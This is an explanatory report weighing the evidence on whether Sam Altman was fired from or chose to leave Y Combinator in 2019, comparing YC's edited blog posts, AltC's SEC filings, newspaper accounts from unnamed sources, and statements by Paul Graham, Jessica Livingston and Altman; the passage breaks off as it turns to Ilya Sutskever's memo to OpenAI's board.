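# Sam Altman's departure from Y Combinator and the dispute over whether he was pushed out

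## Altman's two jobs and the written record of his exit

From 2014 to 2019, Sam Altman was president of Y Combinator (YC), a firm that invests small sums in very young companies and coaches them. For most of that time he also helped build OpenAI, the artificial intelligence company he now runs. In November 2023 the Washington Post reported that Paul Graham, YC's co-founder, had flown from Britain to tell Altman to leave. Graham has said repeatedly that nobody fired Altman, who only had to choose between the two jobs.

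### YC, its partners and OpenAI

Graham and Jessica Livingston, who are married, founded YC with two others in 2005. Twice a year the firm takes in a group of startups, called a batch. In 2019 each startup got $150,000 and three months of coaching, then pitched to outside investors at an event called Demo Day (Somerville, 2019, *Sam Altman steps down as president of startup program Y Combinator*, Reuters). Airbnb, Dropbox and the self-driving car company Cruise came through the programme. In March 2019 YC counted 1,900 companies in its network, with a combined market value of around $150 billion (Y Combinator, 2019).

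The partners are the senior members who interview applicants, decide which startups to fund and advise them afterwards. YC described itself in 2019 as "run as a partnership", according to People Matters' *Silicon Valley Accelerator Y Combinator’s President Sam Altman to step down*. A YC president has limited power over the startups because YC owns only a small share of each. "At best you can govern—you don't get to, like, rule," Altman told Fortune, according to *Sam Altman learned at Y Combinator that powerful leaders can govern* (Sataua, 2026). It is harder to find out who governed the president. Graham announced Altman's appointment in a blog post, and Altman later announced his change of title and his successor in two others. None of the three posts mentions a board or a vote.

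The appointment came on 21 February 2014. In *Sam Altman for President* (2014), Graham wrote that YC had to grow and that he was "not the best person to grow it". He had known Altman since 2005, when YC funded Altman's location-sharing app, Loopt, in its first batch. He had spent more than a year recruiting Altman for the job. He and Livingston thought Altman was better suited to run YC than anyone else they had met in nine years, and he called Altman "fearsomely effective and yet fundamentally benevolent".

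Two and a half years later, Altman widened the job. In *YC Changes* (2016), posted on 13 September, he gave himself the title of President of YC Group, which included the startup programme, a fund for more mature companies, a research arm called YC Research and a planned online class. He made Michael Seibel chief executive of the startup programme and kept for himself the task of starting new units. The post listed OpenAI first among the four groups that YC Research was supporting.

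OpenAI grew up partly inside YC, at least on paper. Altman co-founded it as a nonprofit in 2015, and VentureBeat's *Y Combinator president Sam Altman steps down to focus on OpenAI* lists YC Research, Livingston and Altman himself among the backers behind its $1 billion in funding. That money was only pledged, and by 2019 OpenAI had collected $130 million, none of it from YC Research, according to TechCrunch reporting cited in Wikipedia's *Sam Altman*. Altman co-chaired OpenAI's board with Elon Musk until Musk left in 2018. Through 2017, according to Wikipedia, two other co-founders ran OpenAI day to day and Altman checked in about once a week. People at YC would have known about his role at OpenAI, but the role grew, and in March 2019 he became its chief executive.

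On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it (O'Brien, 2023, *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*). He returned within five days under a largely new board. The Washington Post published its story about YC that same week.

### Four ways to leave a job

Much of the dispute is over the word "fired", which people on both sides use loosely. A dismissal ends someone's job by a decision that the person cannot refuse. In a forced resignation, someone resigns because people with influence have made clear that he or she must go. An ultimatum here is a demand that Altman choose between running YC and running OpenAI, where either choice would be acceptable to those making the demand. In a mutual parting, both sides want the job to end.

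Suppose Nora manages a theatre and has started a film studio on the side. If the owner tells her Friday is her last day, she has been dismissed. If the owner has no right to end her contract, but the owner and senior staff keep telling her she has to go until she resigns, that is a forced resignation. If the owner tells her to choose between the theatre and the studio, and would happily keep her if she chose the theatre, that is an ultimatum. If she and the owner agree that the studio needs her more, the departure is mutual.

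These cases differ in what would have happened if Nora had offered to close the studio and stay. In the first two, the offer would have gotten her nothing. Under the ultimatum, she would have kept the theatre. In the mutual parting, nobody had asked her to give up anything, and the owner might well have said yes. But in every case, the notice in the lobby could read "Nora is stepping down to concentrate on her film studio."

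An ultimatum can be hard to distinguish from a dismissal, mostly because the person who sets it may also be able to fire anyone who refuses to choose. *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, a commentary on the dispute, accepts Graham's version for the sake of argument and still places Altman's exit somewhere between the two. It reasons that Altman held two incompatible posts and gave one up when someone who could fire him asked: "That isn't being fired. It also isn't entirely not being fired." The commentary settles on "forced to choose" or perhaps "effectively fired". The second label is too strong if Altman could have kept YC by leaving OpenAI. If he never had that option, the choice was only a courtesy and "ultimatum" is the wrong word.

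### Which announcement came first

YC announced the change on Friday 8 March 2019, in a blog post of general updates. People Matters quoted YC as writing that "Sam is transitioning to Chairman of YC" and reported that he had shifted his operational responsibilities to other partners. YC said this would let him spend more time on OpenAI. The date is secure because Somerville filed her Reuters story that day and attributed the news to YC's post of "Friday".

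OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, on Monday 11 March, with Altman as chief executive. The evidence for the exact day is a little weaker. Wikipedia cites a copy of OpenAI's announcement archived on 11 March, so the page was public by then. Somerville was still describing OpenAI as a nonprofit on the 8th, and so was VentureBeat in its coverage of the YC news. YC's notice therefore came three days before OpenAI's announcement.

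The three days between the announcements show little beyond the order in which the public heard the news. O'Brien dates the subsidiary's incorporation to 2018, months before either announcement, so the people involved may have known for a long time that Altman would be running a company with investors.

Some accounts date the notice about Altman's chairmanship to May 2019 instead of March. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, writing in the New Yorker in April 2026, described a May post about YC's new president, with an asterisk leading to the line about the chairmanship. Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) reproduces the passage. The May post was the second of two. In it, on 20 May, Altman (2019) announced that Geoff Ralston, a YC partner for eight years, was taking over from him as president. Reporters had already quoted the chairman wording in March, though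 it may have appeared again in May as a footnote. The May post had no such footnote in April 2024, but by then YC had also removed the wording from the March post, so the missing footnote is weak evidence that it never appeared.

In the body of the May post, Altman wrote that he was excited to focus on OpenAI more fully and that he would "of course, remain an advisor to YC". Adviser is a much lesser title than chairman, which YC had promised ten weeks earlier. If the text is as he first published it, Altman himself had stopped using the word "chairman" by 20 May.

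### The chairmanship that came and went

YC's original sentence said that Altman "is transitioning" to chairman and "has shifted" his operational duties, meaning that the handover of work was complete but the new title was still to come. Within hours, Somerville wrote that Altman was "remaining chairman at the company", as if he already held the post, and VentureBeat described him as continuing at YC as its chair.

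YC then changed its text twice. According to the New Yorker passage in Daring Fireball, a few months after May 2019 the line became "Sam Altman stepped away from any formal position at YC", and YC later removed it altogether. Nobody has published exact dates for either edit. Wikipedia says Altman's relationship with YC ended in early 2020, which roughly fits the first edit. The second had happened by April 2024, when the Y Combinator post still had its date of 8 March 2019 and its news about Demo Day and a possible move to San Francisco, but did not mention Altman or his departure as president, or note that it had been edited.

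YC's partners never approved Altman's appointment as chairman, according to Wikipedia, which would explain why the title vanished. Wikipedia calls the chairman claim false, citing a Wall Street Journal article of December 2023 and a Business Times article of April 2024, both published more than four years after the event. But the claim first appeared on YC's own blog, under the byline "by Y Combinator" with no individual named. Either somebody announced the chairmanship before the partners had agreed to it, or the partners had seemed to agree and then did not approve it.

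The chairman title was still in use elsewhere in 2021. That year Altman and the banker Michael Klein set up AltC Acquisition Corp, a blank check company, which is a shell that raises money from the public and then looks for a business to merge with. Investors in such a shell have little to judge except the people running it, so the biographies in its filings matter more than usual. AltC registered its share offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, on 15 March 2021, according to Embarc's *AltC Acquisition Corp*. Renaissance Capital (2021) summarised the filing that day and called Altman "Chairman and former President of Y Combinator". The biography itself, which SPACInsider's *AltC Acquisition Corp* reprints, was more specific: Altman "currently serves as the Chairman of the board of directors" of YC and of two energy companies, Helion and Oklo.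 YC's blog had never mentioned a board. The offering raised $500 million that July.

AltC's annual report for 2021, filed with the SEC after the 2021 filing that people usually cite, describes Altman as YC's chairman in both the introduction and the directors' biographies. Altman signed the report as chief executive on 31 March 2022, three years after the blog post and about two years after he and YC had cut ties.

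Altman told the New Yorker that he was not aware of the filing's description of him until much later. The annual report gives his age as 35, the same as in the March 2021 version, although he had turned 36 in between. Four of the five other people in both documents are a year older in the second. This counts slightly in his favour, because whoever prepared the report seems to have updated the sentence about his role at AltC and copied most of the rest, which looks more like carelessness than a fresh attempt to claim the title. It does not explain how the line got into the first filing, and it does not quite excuse him, since the biography was his own and only a few sentences long, and he signed the document that contained it.

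The dates, with the place where each one can be checked:

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2014 | Graham announces Altman as YC's president | Graham |
| 2015 | OpenAI starts as a nonprofit, with YC Research among its named backers | VentureBeat |
| 13 September 2016 | Altman becomes President of YC Group and lists OpenAI under YC Research | Altman |
| 8 March 2019 | YC announces that Altman "is transitioning to Chairman" | Somerville, People Matters |
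| 11 March 2019 | OpenAI announces its for-profit subsidiary | Wikipedia |
| 20 May 2019 | Altman names Ralston as president and calls himself an adviser | Altman |
| Late 2019 or early 2020 (approximate) | YC changes the line to "stepped away from any formal position" | Daring Fireball |
| 15 March 2021 | AltC's registration calls Altman chairman of YC's board | SPACInsider, Embarc |
| 31 March 2022 | Altman signs an annual report that repeats the claim | SEC |
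| By April 2024 | YC's March 2019 post no longer mentions Altman | Y Combinator |

These documents are all, in effect, public notices or filings that copied from them. They are good evidence of titles, dates and changes of wording. The changes suggest that the terms of Altman's exit may not have been settled, because a firm that has agreed terms with its outgoing president does not normally announce a chairmanship and then withdraw it. But the partners may have blocked the title, or Altman may have lost interest in it as OpenAI grew, and YC's edits would look the same either way. The documents do not record what Graham or Livingston told Altman before 8 March, how hard they pressed him, or why. Most importantly, they do not show whether he could have given up OpenAI and stayed, which is the difference between an ultimatum and a forced resignation. Only the people who were there can speak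 to that, and most of those who first did so were unwilling to be named.

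## What journalists were told by unnamed sources

The first account of how Altman left YC came out on 22 November 2023, five days after OpenAI's board dismissed him and on the same day he announced his return. Dwoskin and Tiku (2023) reported in the Washington Post article *Altman's polarizing past hints at OpenAI board's reason for firing him* that Graham had removed him. The Wall Street Journal and the New Yorker published their accounts in December 2023 and April 2026. All three relied mostly on unnamed sources for their reporting on YC.

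### The Washington Post and the flight from Britain

Three people "familiar with the incident" told the Post that Graham had flown from the United Kingdom to San Francisco to get rid of Altman, according to *Sam Altman's polarizing past hints at OpenAI board's reason for firing him*, Gulf News' reprint of the Post article. Two of them and a fourth person described the complaints behind the trip: Altman had a reputation for putting personal priorities ahead of his official duties, and he was away so often that he annoyed his peers and some of the startups he was supposed to be helping. One person said OpenAI was the largest of those priorities. Graham did not respond to the Post's request for comment.

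Of these four people, three supported the story of the flight, three supported the complaints, and only one put OpenAI at the top of the list. The Post did not say whether any of them was a YC partner or had been in the room. "Familiar with the incident" could describe someone who sat in on the conversation or someone who heard about it later.

The Post also reported a concern about Altman's investments in startups he discovered through YC, which he made using a fund he had created with his brother Jack. Other founders did the same, according to the Post, and YC later limited the practice. The Post treated this as unrelated to his exit.

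The timing probably affected the story. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 or so employees had threatened to quit unless Altman came back, and the board had still not given a specific reason for dismissing him. The Post offered the YC episode as a clue to the reason, describing Graham's worries as ones that "would be echoed by OpenAI's board". Anyone who talked to the paper that week would have known how it would use their accounts. Those accounts may still be true, but people were recalling events from more than four years earlier during a fight over whether Altman could be trusted, and that may have influenced which parts they brought up.

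The wording quickly got stronger, partly within the Post's own article. The subheading said that Altman's mentor had asked him to leave. The body said that Graham had come to give him "the boot" and called the exit Altman's "initial firing". The Post used the same phrase further down for the OpenAI dismissal, so it doesn't seem to have chosen it very carefully.

Other outlets then dropped the softer version. Al-Sibai wrote in *This Apparently Wasn’t the First Time Sam Altman Was Dramatically Fired*, published on the website Futurism, that the Post had revealed that YC "fired" Altman and that Graham "did the sacking". One of the Post's sources had complained about a "school of loose management" in which people put themselves first, and the Post ran the remark directly after the passage on Altman's investments. Al-Sibai placed it directly after the account of the flight, which makes selfishness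 look like the reason for the sacking, and left out the complaints about OpenAI and his colleagues' complaints about how often Altman was away.

### The Wall Street Journal and the partners who lost faith

The Journal's article, *Sam Altman's Knack for Dodging Bullets*, covered his whole career, spanning three organisations and nearly two decades. It drew on interviews with dozens of executives, engineers, employees, investors and friends of Altman. For the claims about YC, it cited "people familiar with the matter" and did not say how many there were.

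By early 2018, these people said, Altman was barely present at YC's headquarters in Mountain View and was spending more of his time at OpenAI. Longtime partners began to lose faith in him as a leader. They alleged that he had put personal projects, including OpenAI, ahead of his duties as president, and in 2019 the firm's leaders asked him to resign. The Journal's account does not mention a flight from Britain. It does not name the leaders either, although Graham told its reporters on the record that Livingston was the one who acted.

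Two other details help explain why the partners were so annoyed. YC Research, which housed OpenAI, carried the firm's name but had operated since 2015 without the longtime partners' involvement. Altman had also barred other partners from running their own investment funds while he kept Hydrazine, the fund he had launched in 2012. The partners he barred included Garry Tan, who was YC's chief executive by the time the article came out, and Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit. Neither responded to the Journal.

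If Hydrazine is the fund that the Post described, the two newspapers gave quite different impressions of it. The Post portrayed Altman as doing what other founders did before YC tightened the rules, while the Journal portrayed him as exempting himself from a rule he made for everybody else. Partners would understandably resent such an exemption, but that also gives some of them a motive to speak badly of him.

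The Journal added that Altman had proposed becoming chairman and had published the announcement of the change himself, although the partners had never agreed to it. This claim is more serious than what YC's edited blog post can show, because it holds Altman responsible for the false title. The article does not make clear who told the Journal this.

Being "asked to resign" may have meant that Altman was forced out, but a firm can also ask its president to resign and back down if he refuses. The Journal did not report what YC's leaders would have done if Altman had refused or had offered to give up OpenAI.

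### The New Yorker and the question of resistance

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz worked on their New Yorker article for about a year and a half. Farrow said in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that they talked to "well over a hundred" people. Most of the article is about OpenAI, and YC's side of the exit takes up two paragraphs, which Daring Fireball quotes in full.

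According to the New Yorker, by 2018 several partners were so frustrated with Altman's behaviour that they complained to Graham. Graham and Livingston then "apparently had a frank conversation" with Altman. Afterwards, Graham started telling people that Altman had agreed to leave but was resisting in practice. The magazine also reported that Graham had said in private that Altman was out because the partners mistrusted him, which Graham publicly denies.

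Altman told Farrow and Marantz that he did not resist leaving, and he has long maintained that YC never fired him. Farrow said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that they had spoken to Altman more than a dozen times, so he had plenty of opportunity to reply.

Both descriptions may be honest. Months passed between the partners' complaints and the March 2019 announcement, and during the handover Altman was telling some partners that he would resign as president but become chairman. Someone who agrees to leave and then negotiates for a title might seem to Graham to be resisting, while thinking of himself as arranging an orderly exit. The New Yorker did not describe any specific steps Altman took to delay his departure, which makes the charge much harder to judge.

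The evidence for resistance is also indirect, because it comes from people repeating what Graham told them about Altman. Farrow and Marantz may have heard about the frank conversation second-hand too, since they used the word "apparently". They gave no date for it, so it is unclear whether it took place before Altman and his colleagues had decided that he would run OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary.

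Farrow and Marantz attributed their account to "several Y.C. founders and partners" and to "contemporaneous materials" (documents from the time). "Founders" could mean YC's four founders or any of the thousands of entrepreneurs whose startups went through the programme, whom people in Silicon Valley also call "YC founders". Most of those entrepreneurs would know very little about a dispute among the partners.

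The documents could be stronger evidence than interviews, because nobody writing in 2018 or early 2019 could have been influenced by Altman's later dismissal from OpenAI. But the passage does not describe them. An email in which Graham told Altman to leave Y Combinator, whatever he decided about OpenAI, would settle most of the dispute, while a message between partners about Altman missing meetings would settle very little.

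According to Farrow and Marantz, all of this material indicates that the parting was "not entirely mutual". This cautious wording rules out a parting that both sides wanted equally, but is consistent with either an ultimatum or a forced resignation. Elsewhere in the same paragraph, they used stronger language to describe what Graham had said in private, writing that Altman was "removed" and referring to "his removal".

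### Where the three accounts differ

| | Washington Post, November 2023 | Wall Street Journal, December 2023 | New Yorker, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of complaint | Not given; Graham acts in 2019 | Not given; Altman barely present by early 2018 | By 2018 |
| Who acted | Graham | YC's leaders; Graham names Livingston | Graham and Livingston, after partners complained |
| Stated reason | Absence and self-interest, with OpenAI the main distraction | Personal projects, including OpenAI, ahead of YC | Frustration with his behaviour, and mistrust |
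| Sourcing | Four unnamed people | Unnamed people, number not given; Graham and Livingston on the record | "Several" unnamed founders and partners; undescribed documents; Graham and Altman on the record |

The stated reason matters a lot in judging what kind of exit this was. If staff complain that Nora, the theatre manager with a film studio on the side, is never at the theatre, she can fix that by closing the studio, and the owner has every reason to let her choose between the two. Closing the studio doesn't help if they complain that they can't believe what she tells them.

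The complaints in the Post and the Journal about Altman's absence are compatible with an ultimatum to choose between YC and OpenAI. The mistrust reported in the New Yorker is much harder to reconcile with one, and the Post's complaint about self-interest falls somewhere in between. Partners may well have both objected to his absence and mistrusted him. The New Yorker quoted Graham's public statement that YC wanted Altman to choose, not to leave. But none of the three publications reported that Altman had offered to give up OpenAI, and none gave an unnamed source's view of whether YC would have kept him if he had.

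### Could the same few people be behind all three?

The publications agree that people at YC were unhappy with Altman before he left, and that someone senior raised this with him. Their agreement is stronger evidence if the reporters spoke to different people, but none of them published enough to tell whether they did. The four people who spoke to the Post could in principle have supplied all three accounts, or there could have been a dozen or more sources.

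Some overlap among the sources seems likely, because few people knew what had happened. The Journal reported that for years even Altman's close associates, including Peter Thiel, the first backer of Hydrazine, did not know the circumstances of his exit. Farrow and Marantz also came to the story after others had published on it, and Farrow praised earlier work on Altman by the journalists Keach Hagey and Karen Hao in an interview with The Verge. By 2026 any source could have read the 2023 articles and confused what they had read with what they remembered.

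On the other hand, the accounts differ more than they would if one small group had told all three publications the same story. Only the Post mentions the flight, only the Journal mentions the ban on partners' funds, and only the New Yorker includes the claim that Altman resisted. The Post describes Graham's actions without mentioning Livingston, while the Journal reports that Graham gave her the credit. That last difference would probably have disappeared if the sources had been repeating one another.

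A bigger problem is that even separate sources could have gotten the important parts from the same person. Partners could see for themselves that Altman was away, and they knew whether they were unhappy about it. But unless they were present when Graham or Livingston spoke to him, they could only have learned what was said, and why, from someone who was. Ten partners repeating what Graham told them would still amount to one witness. Graham also disputes what they say he told them. He has recalled a partner telling him about the unhappiness, according to Daring Fireball, but he places that conversation after Altman had resigned.

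The unnamed sources are much better evidence about the mood at YC than about the terms of Altman's exit. Reporters at three publications are unlikely to have all been misled about whether partners were fed up with him, but partners who wanted him gone could more easily have assumed, when he left, that he'd had no choice.

### What anonymity costs the reader

The reporters know who their sources are and can judge how much each one saw, but their readers can't. The Post said it granted anonymity so that people could speak candidly about private deliberations, which is a normal reason. Farrow told The Verge that sources were "really, really leery" of being quoted about Altman at the start of his reporting and far more open by the end. Even so, the New Yorker's passage on YC, published seven years after Altman left, names no partner who complained.

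Altman's admirers were more willing to be named. The investors Ron Conway and Keith Rabois both praised him on the record in the Post, and Rabois attributed the hostility toward him to envy. Praising a powerful man is less risky than criticizing him, so the shortage of named critics is weak evidence that he had few.

Anonymity also hides what the sources stood to gain or lose, whereas readers who know Graham's interests can discount his words accordingly. Gruber (2026), who writes Daring Fireball, reported that YC owns about 0.6% of OpenAI, a stake worth over $5 billion at the company's $852 billion valuation. He argued that publications should disclose this when they quote Graham on Altman's character. The 0.6% figure itself comes from an unnamed source. Gruber also wrote that Graham personally has billions at stake, but the figure doesn't establish this because Gruber did not say how much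 of YC's holding belongs to Graham.

Readers can't weigh the partners' motives, because they are described in print only as "familiar with the matter". One partner might have lost a fund because of Altman's ban and still be angry about it, which would be a reason to trust the account less. Another might share in YC's stake in OpenAI and so have been speaking against his or her own financial interest, which would be a reason to trust it more.

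## What Graham, Livingston and Altman say happened

Paul Graham, Jessica Livingston and Sam Altman all deny that YC fired Altman. Nearly all of their public account comes from Graham. He says Livingston was the one who spoke to Altman, but her only published comment on the departure is that Graham, her husband, is right. Altman has said little beyond the denial.

### Graham's statements, 2023 to 2026

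Graham ignored the Post's questions in November 2023, but he answered the Journal's a month later. "If anyone 'fired' Sam, it was Jessica, not me," he said, according to *Sam Altman’s Knack for Dodging Bullets*. He added that "fired" was the wrong word "because he agreed immediately". The article doesn't report him saying anything about a choice between YC and OpenAI. He may have mentioned one that the Journal cut, but as printed, his objection rests entirely on Altman having agreed. That's a poor reason to reject the word, because people who know they have lost often agree at once.

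Graham gave a fuller account on X on 30 May 2024, in a post that Daring Fireball reproduces. He wrote that Altman had been running both YC and OpenAI for several years when OpenAI announced that it would have a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as chief executive. "We (specifically Jessica)" then told Altman that if he was going to work full-time on OpenAI, they should find someone else to run YC, and he agreed. "We didn't want him to leave, just to choose one or the other," Graham wrote. If Altman had offered to find another chief executive for OpenAI and give YC all his time, "we'd have been fine with that too".

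In 2026 Graham made a different argument to the New Yorker. "We didn't have the legal power to fire anyone," he said, and he and Livingston could only "apply moral pressure". After the article came out in April, he returned to X to reject the article's claim that they had "removed" Altman because partners distrusted him. He wrote that he was insisting on this because "it's so annoying to read false accounts of my own actions", not to defend Altman.

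These statements don't directly contradict one another, but "moral pressure" is hard to reconcile with the rest. If Altman was free to choose either job and agreed immediately, it is unclear why he would have needed pressure. Graham may only have meant that moral pressure was the most he could have used, since he had retired as president in 2014, but he used the phrase in a statement about how Altman left.

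### "Lying to us all the time"

According to a secondhand account in the New Yorker, Graham told YC colleagues that before Altman's removal, "Sam had been lying to us all the time."

In his reply, which Daring Fireball also quotes, Graham described the conversation he thinks the magazine had heard about. After Altman resigned, a YC partner told Graham that some partners, himself included, had been unhappy with how Altman ran the firm. Graham answered that Altman had told him and Livingston that all the partners were happy, so Altman was "either out of touch or lying to us".

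Someone retelling that conversation could easily have dropped "out of touch" and kept "lying". "All the time" might have started as a complaint that Altman kept giving the same assurance. But the New Yorker wrote of "colleagues", while Graham remembers one partner. There may have been two conversations, in which case Graham's explanation would cover only one.

Graham also argued that the false assurance was not unusual. Every YC president tends to tell the founders that the partners are happy, he wrote, and Altman's successor had been mistaken about it too. In his view, presidents don't like to admit, even to themselves, that they are running the firm badly. He and Livingston have since learned to ask the partners directly. This explanation is believable, and it would account for Graham not hearing about the partners' long-running discontent with Altman, since he relied on Altman for news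 of them. Even so, Graham says he thought Altman might have lied to him about the state of the firm.

Gruber noticed that Graham's posts that week denied the removal without ever calling Altman honest. Graham came a little closer later that month, as Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. He wrote that Altman was "not qualitatively different from other powerful people in SV" (Silicon Valley) and that he didn't think Altman was "less honest than Elon", according to The Ringer's *Do You Always Tell the Truth?* (2026). This was much weaker praise than in 2014, when Graham called Altman "fundamentally benevolent". Musk was the man suing Altman, and Graham could think Altman no less honest than Musk while thinking poorly of both.

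### What Livingston and Altman have said

Livingston had a chance to say more in late 2024, when Altman was a guest on The Social Radars, the podcast she hosts with Carolynn Levy, a YC colleague who was once Altman's lawyer. Livingston introduced him as YC's president from 2014 to 2019. She asked how he had recruited startups and stepped into one founder's bitter dispute with an investor. Levy asked for his fondest memories of the job, and he said it had been "mostly great". Livingston then moved on to OpenAI, which she said began as a "side project".

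Nobody mentioned why Altman had left YC, though Livingston did ask him at length about a painful subject, his 2023 dismissal from OpenAI. After Altman had gone, the hosts talked about what they hadn't covered, such as his brief time running Reddit and the details of Loopt, but they didn't mention his exit from YC.

The conversation was affectionate. Livingston called Altman "one of the most formidable founders that we know", and he thanked her for a kind message she had sent during the week OpenAI's board removed him. This counts a little against the idea that she had pushed him out for lying to her, since most people would not host a cheerful hour with someone who had lied to them. But five years had passed, and Altman had become one of the most powerful people in their industry. Livingston might also have skipped the subject of his exit if it had been a routine handover that she thought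 would bore listeners.

The New Yorker reported that Altman has maintained, in public and in recent depositions, that YC never fired him. He also told the magazine that he did not resist leaving. The depositions make his denial somewhat more credible because lying under oath is a crime. But the denial would be true if he had faced an ultimatum or if the parting was mutual. Taken literally, it would be true even if he had been forced to resign. Neither statement covers whether he could have stayed at YC if he had given up OpenAI.

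### Checking the denials against the reporting

Graham's statements contradict some of what reporters published, confirm some of it, and don't touch the rest.

| Claim | Reported by | Graham's response |
|---|---|---|
| Graham flew from Britain to remove Altman | Washington Post | Livingston spoke to Altman; no mention of a flight |
| YC's leaders asked Altman to resign | Wall Street Journal | They wanted him to choose between two jobs |
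| Partners were unhappy with Altman | All three | Some were |
| Partners complained to Graham by 2018 | New Yorker | He recalls a partner telling him after Altman resigned |
| Partners' mistrust was the reason for the exit | New Yorker | Denied |
| Altman agreed to leave, then resisted | New Yorker | He "agreed immediately"; no mention of what followed |
| Altman announced a chairmanship that the partners had not approved | Wall Street Journal | No mention |

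Graham's words "Jessica, not me" contradict the Post's story that he delivered the news himself, but he could still have taken the flight, either with Livingston or separately to arrange the handover. His silence about the flight is weak evidence that it took place, because someone who thinks the whole story is wrong may not bother to correct the travel details.

The 2024 post has a more serious problem with dates. Graham wrote that Livingston spoke to Altman when OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary. OpenAI announced it on 11 March 2019, three days after YC announced that Altman was becoming chairman. Taken literally, Graham's account means that Livingston asked Altman to choose after YC had already announced his new role.

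The most likely explanation is that Graham, writing five years later, worded his account loosely. OpenAI had incorporated the subsidiary in 2018, so Altman could have told Graham and Livingston about his new job months before the public heard of it. But Graham's account depends on the new job having prompted the conversation. If they spoke in 2018, the conversation was closer in time to the partners' complaints, which Graham rejects as the cause.

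Partners could have complained in 2018 and Livingston could still have told Altman to pick one job in 2019. Partners who were tired of an absent president would have welcomed that demand, and she could have made it without mentioning them. The New Yorker's report that partners took their complaints to Graham by 2018 is much harder to reconcile with his memory of the later conversation. He remembers quoting Altman's assurances back to the partner, which makes sense if the news surprised him but would be strange if he had heard the same complaints a year earlier. It may be that he had heard in 2018 only that Altman was never around and learned later that the unhappiness went deeper, or that one of the two accounts is wrong.

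"Agreed immediately" is easier to reconcile with the reported resistance, because The New Yorker also reports that Altman agreed to leave and resisted afterwards. On The Social Radars, Altman described himself as "extremely not a fighter, anti-confrontation". Someone like that might well agree in person and then try to keep part of the job another way, such as by becoming chairman.

If Altman resisted in this way, we still couldn't tell whether he had faced an ultimatum or a forced resignation, because someone who wanted both jobs would dislike having to choose almost as much as having to leave. His resistance would be evidence against a fully mutual parting, though. So is Graham's own account, in which Livingston raised the matter and Altman gave way.

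### Could Altman have chosen YC?

If Graham is right about his legal powers, he and Livingston could not have dismissed Altman. It is unclear from his "we" whether anyone else could have, and the partners evidently had enough say to block the chairmanship. Graham and Livingston might still have forced Altman to resign, because they had plenty of influence. "We asked you to take over YC," Livingston reminded him on the podcast, and having given him the presidency, they could have made it very uncomfortable for him to keep.

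Graham's 2024 post describes an ultimatum, but he reports that Livingston gave Altman a condition, which is a little different. By his account, she told Altman that if he was going to work full-time on OpenAI, they should find someone else for YC. Altman could have taken this as an invitation to choose, or as a polite way of telling him that the search for his replacement had begun. Graham writes that he and Livingston would have been fine with Altman giving up OpenAI to keep YC, but he doesn't write that Livingston told Altman so, and Altman may not have known it.

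Graham's statement could still be honest, but how much it proves depends on when he learned that the partners were unhappy with Altman. If he learned only after Altman resigned, he had little reason to want Altman gone and could easily have accepted him staying. But then he was speaking only for himself and Livingston, without knowing that some of the people who worked under Altman had had enough, and the partners might have pressed for Altman's removal anyway. If the partners had already told Graham in 2018 that they didn't trust Altman, it is hard to believe that he would have been content to keep Altman as long as Altman dropped OpenAI.

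The date of that conversation therefore matters more than most of the argument over the word "fired". Graham's version is quite plausible, since bosses are often the last to hear bad news. The New Yorker's version is based on several sources and some undescribed documents. A dated message from a partner to Graham could show which version is right.

### YC's stake in OpenAI

Graham has a financial reason to protect Altman's reputation. In 2024 he said he had only just learned that YC's later-stage fund had put $10 million into OpenAI. Gruber puts YC's holding in May 2026 at about 0.6% of the company, or more than $5 billion, roughly five hundred times that sum. Outside investors normally supply most of the money in later-stage funds and take most of the gain. If the holding comes from that fund, Graham's own share could be far below the billions that Gruber attributes to him, though even a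 small share of $5 billion is enough to influence what someone says in public.

Altman has an interest of the same kind. The AI critic Gary Marcus, whom Gruber quotes, pointed out in December 2023 that Altman owned part of YC and therefore, indirectly, part of OpenAI. Marcus called Altman's statement that he had no equity in OpenAI "only half the truth". Altman confirmed in court on 12 May 2026 that he held an indirect interest through YC, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyer suggested that Altman had misled the Senate in 2023 by testifying that he had no stake, Tech Brew reported. Altman has repeatedly said that he has no direct stake, which may be accurate. But by saying "no equity" rather than "no direct equity", he gave no hint of his indirect interest, which is a good reason to read "never fired" just as carefully.

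A financial motive doesn't explain Graham's statements very well. If he learned of the investment only in 2024, he didn't know about it in December 2023, when he talked to the Journal and was already rejecting the word "fired." If he was trying to protect a stake, he also had little reason to bring up moral pressure, or to confirm that he had once wondered whether Altman was lying to him, when he could have just written that he trusted Altman.

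Graham has other reasons to prefer his version. He spent more than a year recruiting Altman and then praised his character in print, so it would be embarrassing to admit that the partners had come to mistrust him. He might also want to spare Livingston, whom he named as the person who acted, a reputation for sacking a friend.

In Graham's favour, he took part in these events and speaks about them on the record. He has repeated his claim for years, knowing that Altman or any partner with an old email could disprove it if it were false, so he risks much more by being wrong than an anonymous source does. The three investigations named no partner who disputes his account.

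But Graham may not have heard the crucial conversation himself. He says Livingston was the one who told Altman, and he has never made clear whether he was in the room. The New Yorker says the couple "apparently" spoke to Altman together. If Graham wasn't there, he too is repeating what he was told about the exact words, even if it was his wife who told him. Livingston could say whether she offered Altman the chance to stay, but she has told the press only that her husband was correct.

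## How the episode was used in the case for and against Altman

In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told three of the company's directors that YC had pushed Altman out. No newspaper had yet reported this claim, and Sutskever wanted the directors to fire Altman. Critics have since cited the YC exit as an early sign that Altman can't be trusted with powerful AI.

### The memo to OpenAI's directors

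In a deposition on 1 October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, Sutskever explained how he came to make the claim. According to *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, the independent directors had asked him for evidence to support concerns he had raised with them. He compiled a 52-page memo, mostly from screenshots supplied by Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, and sent it as a disappearing email to Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On the first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

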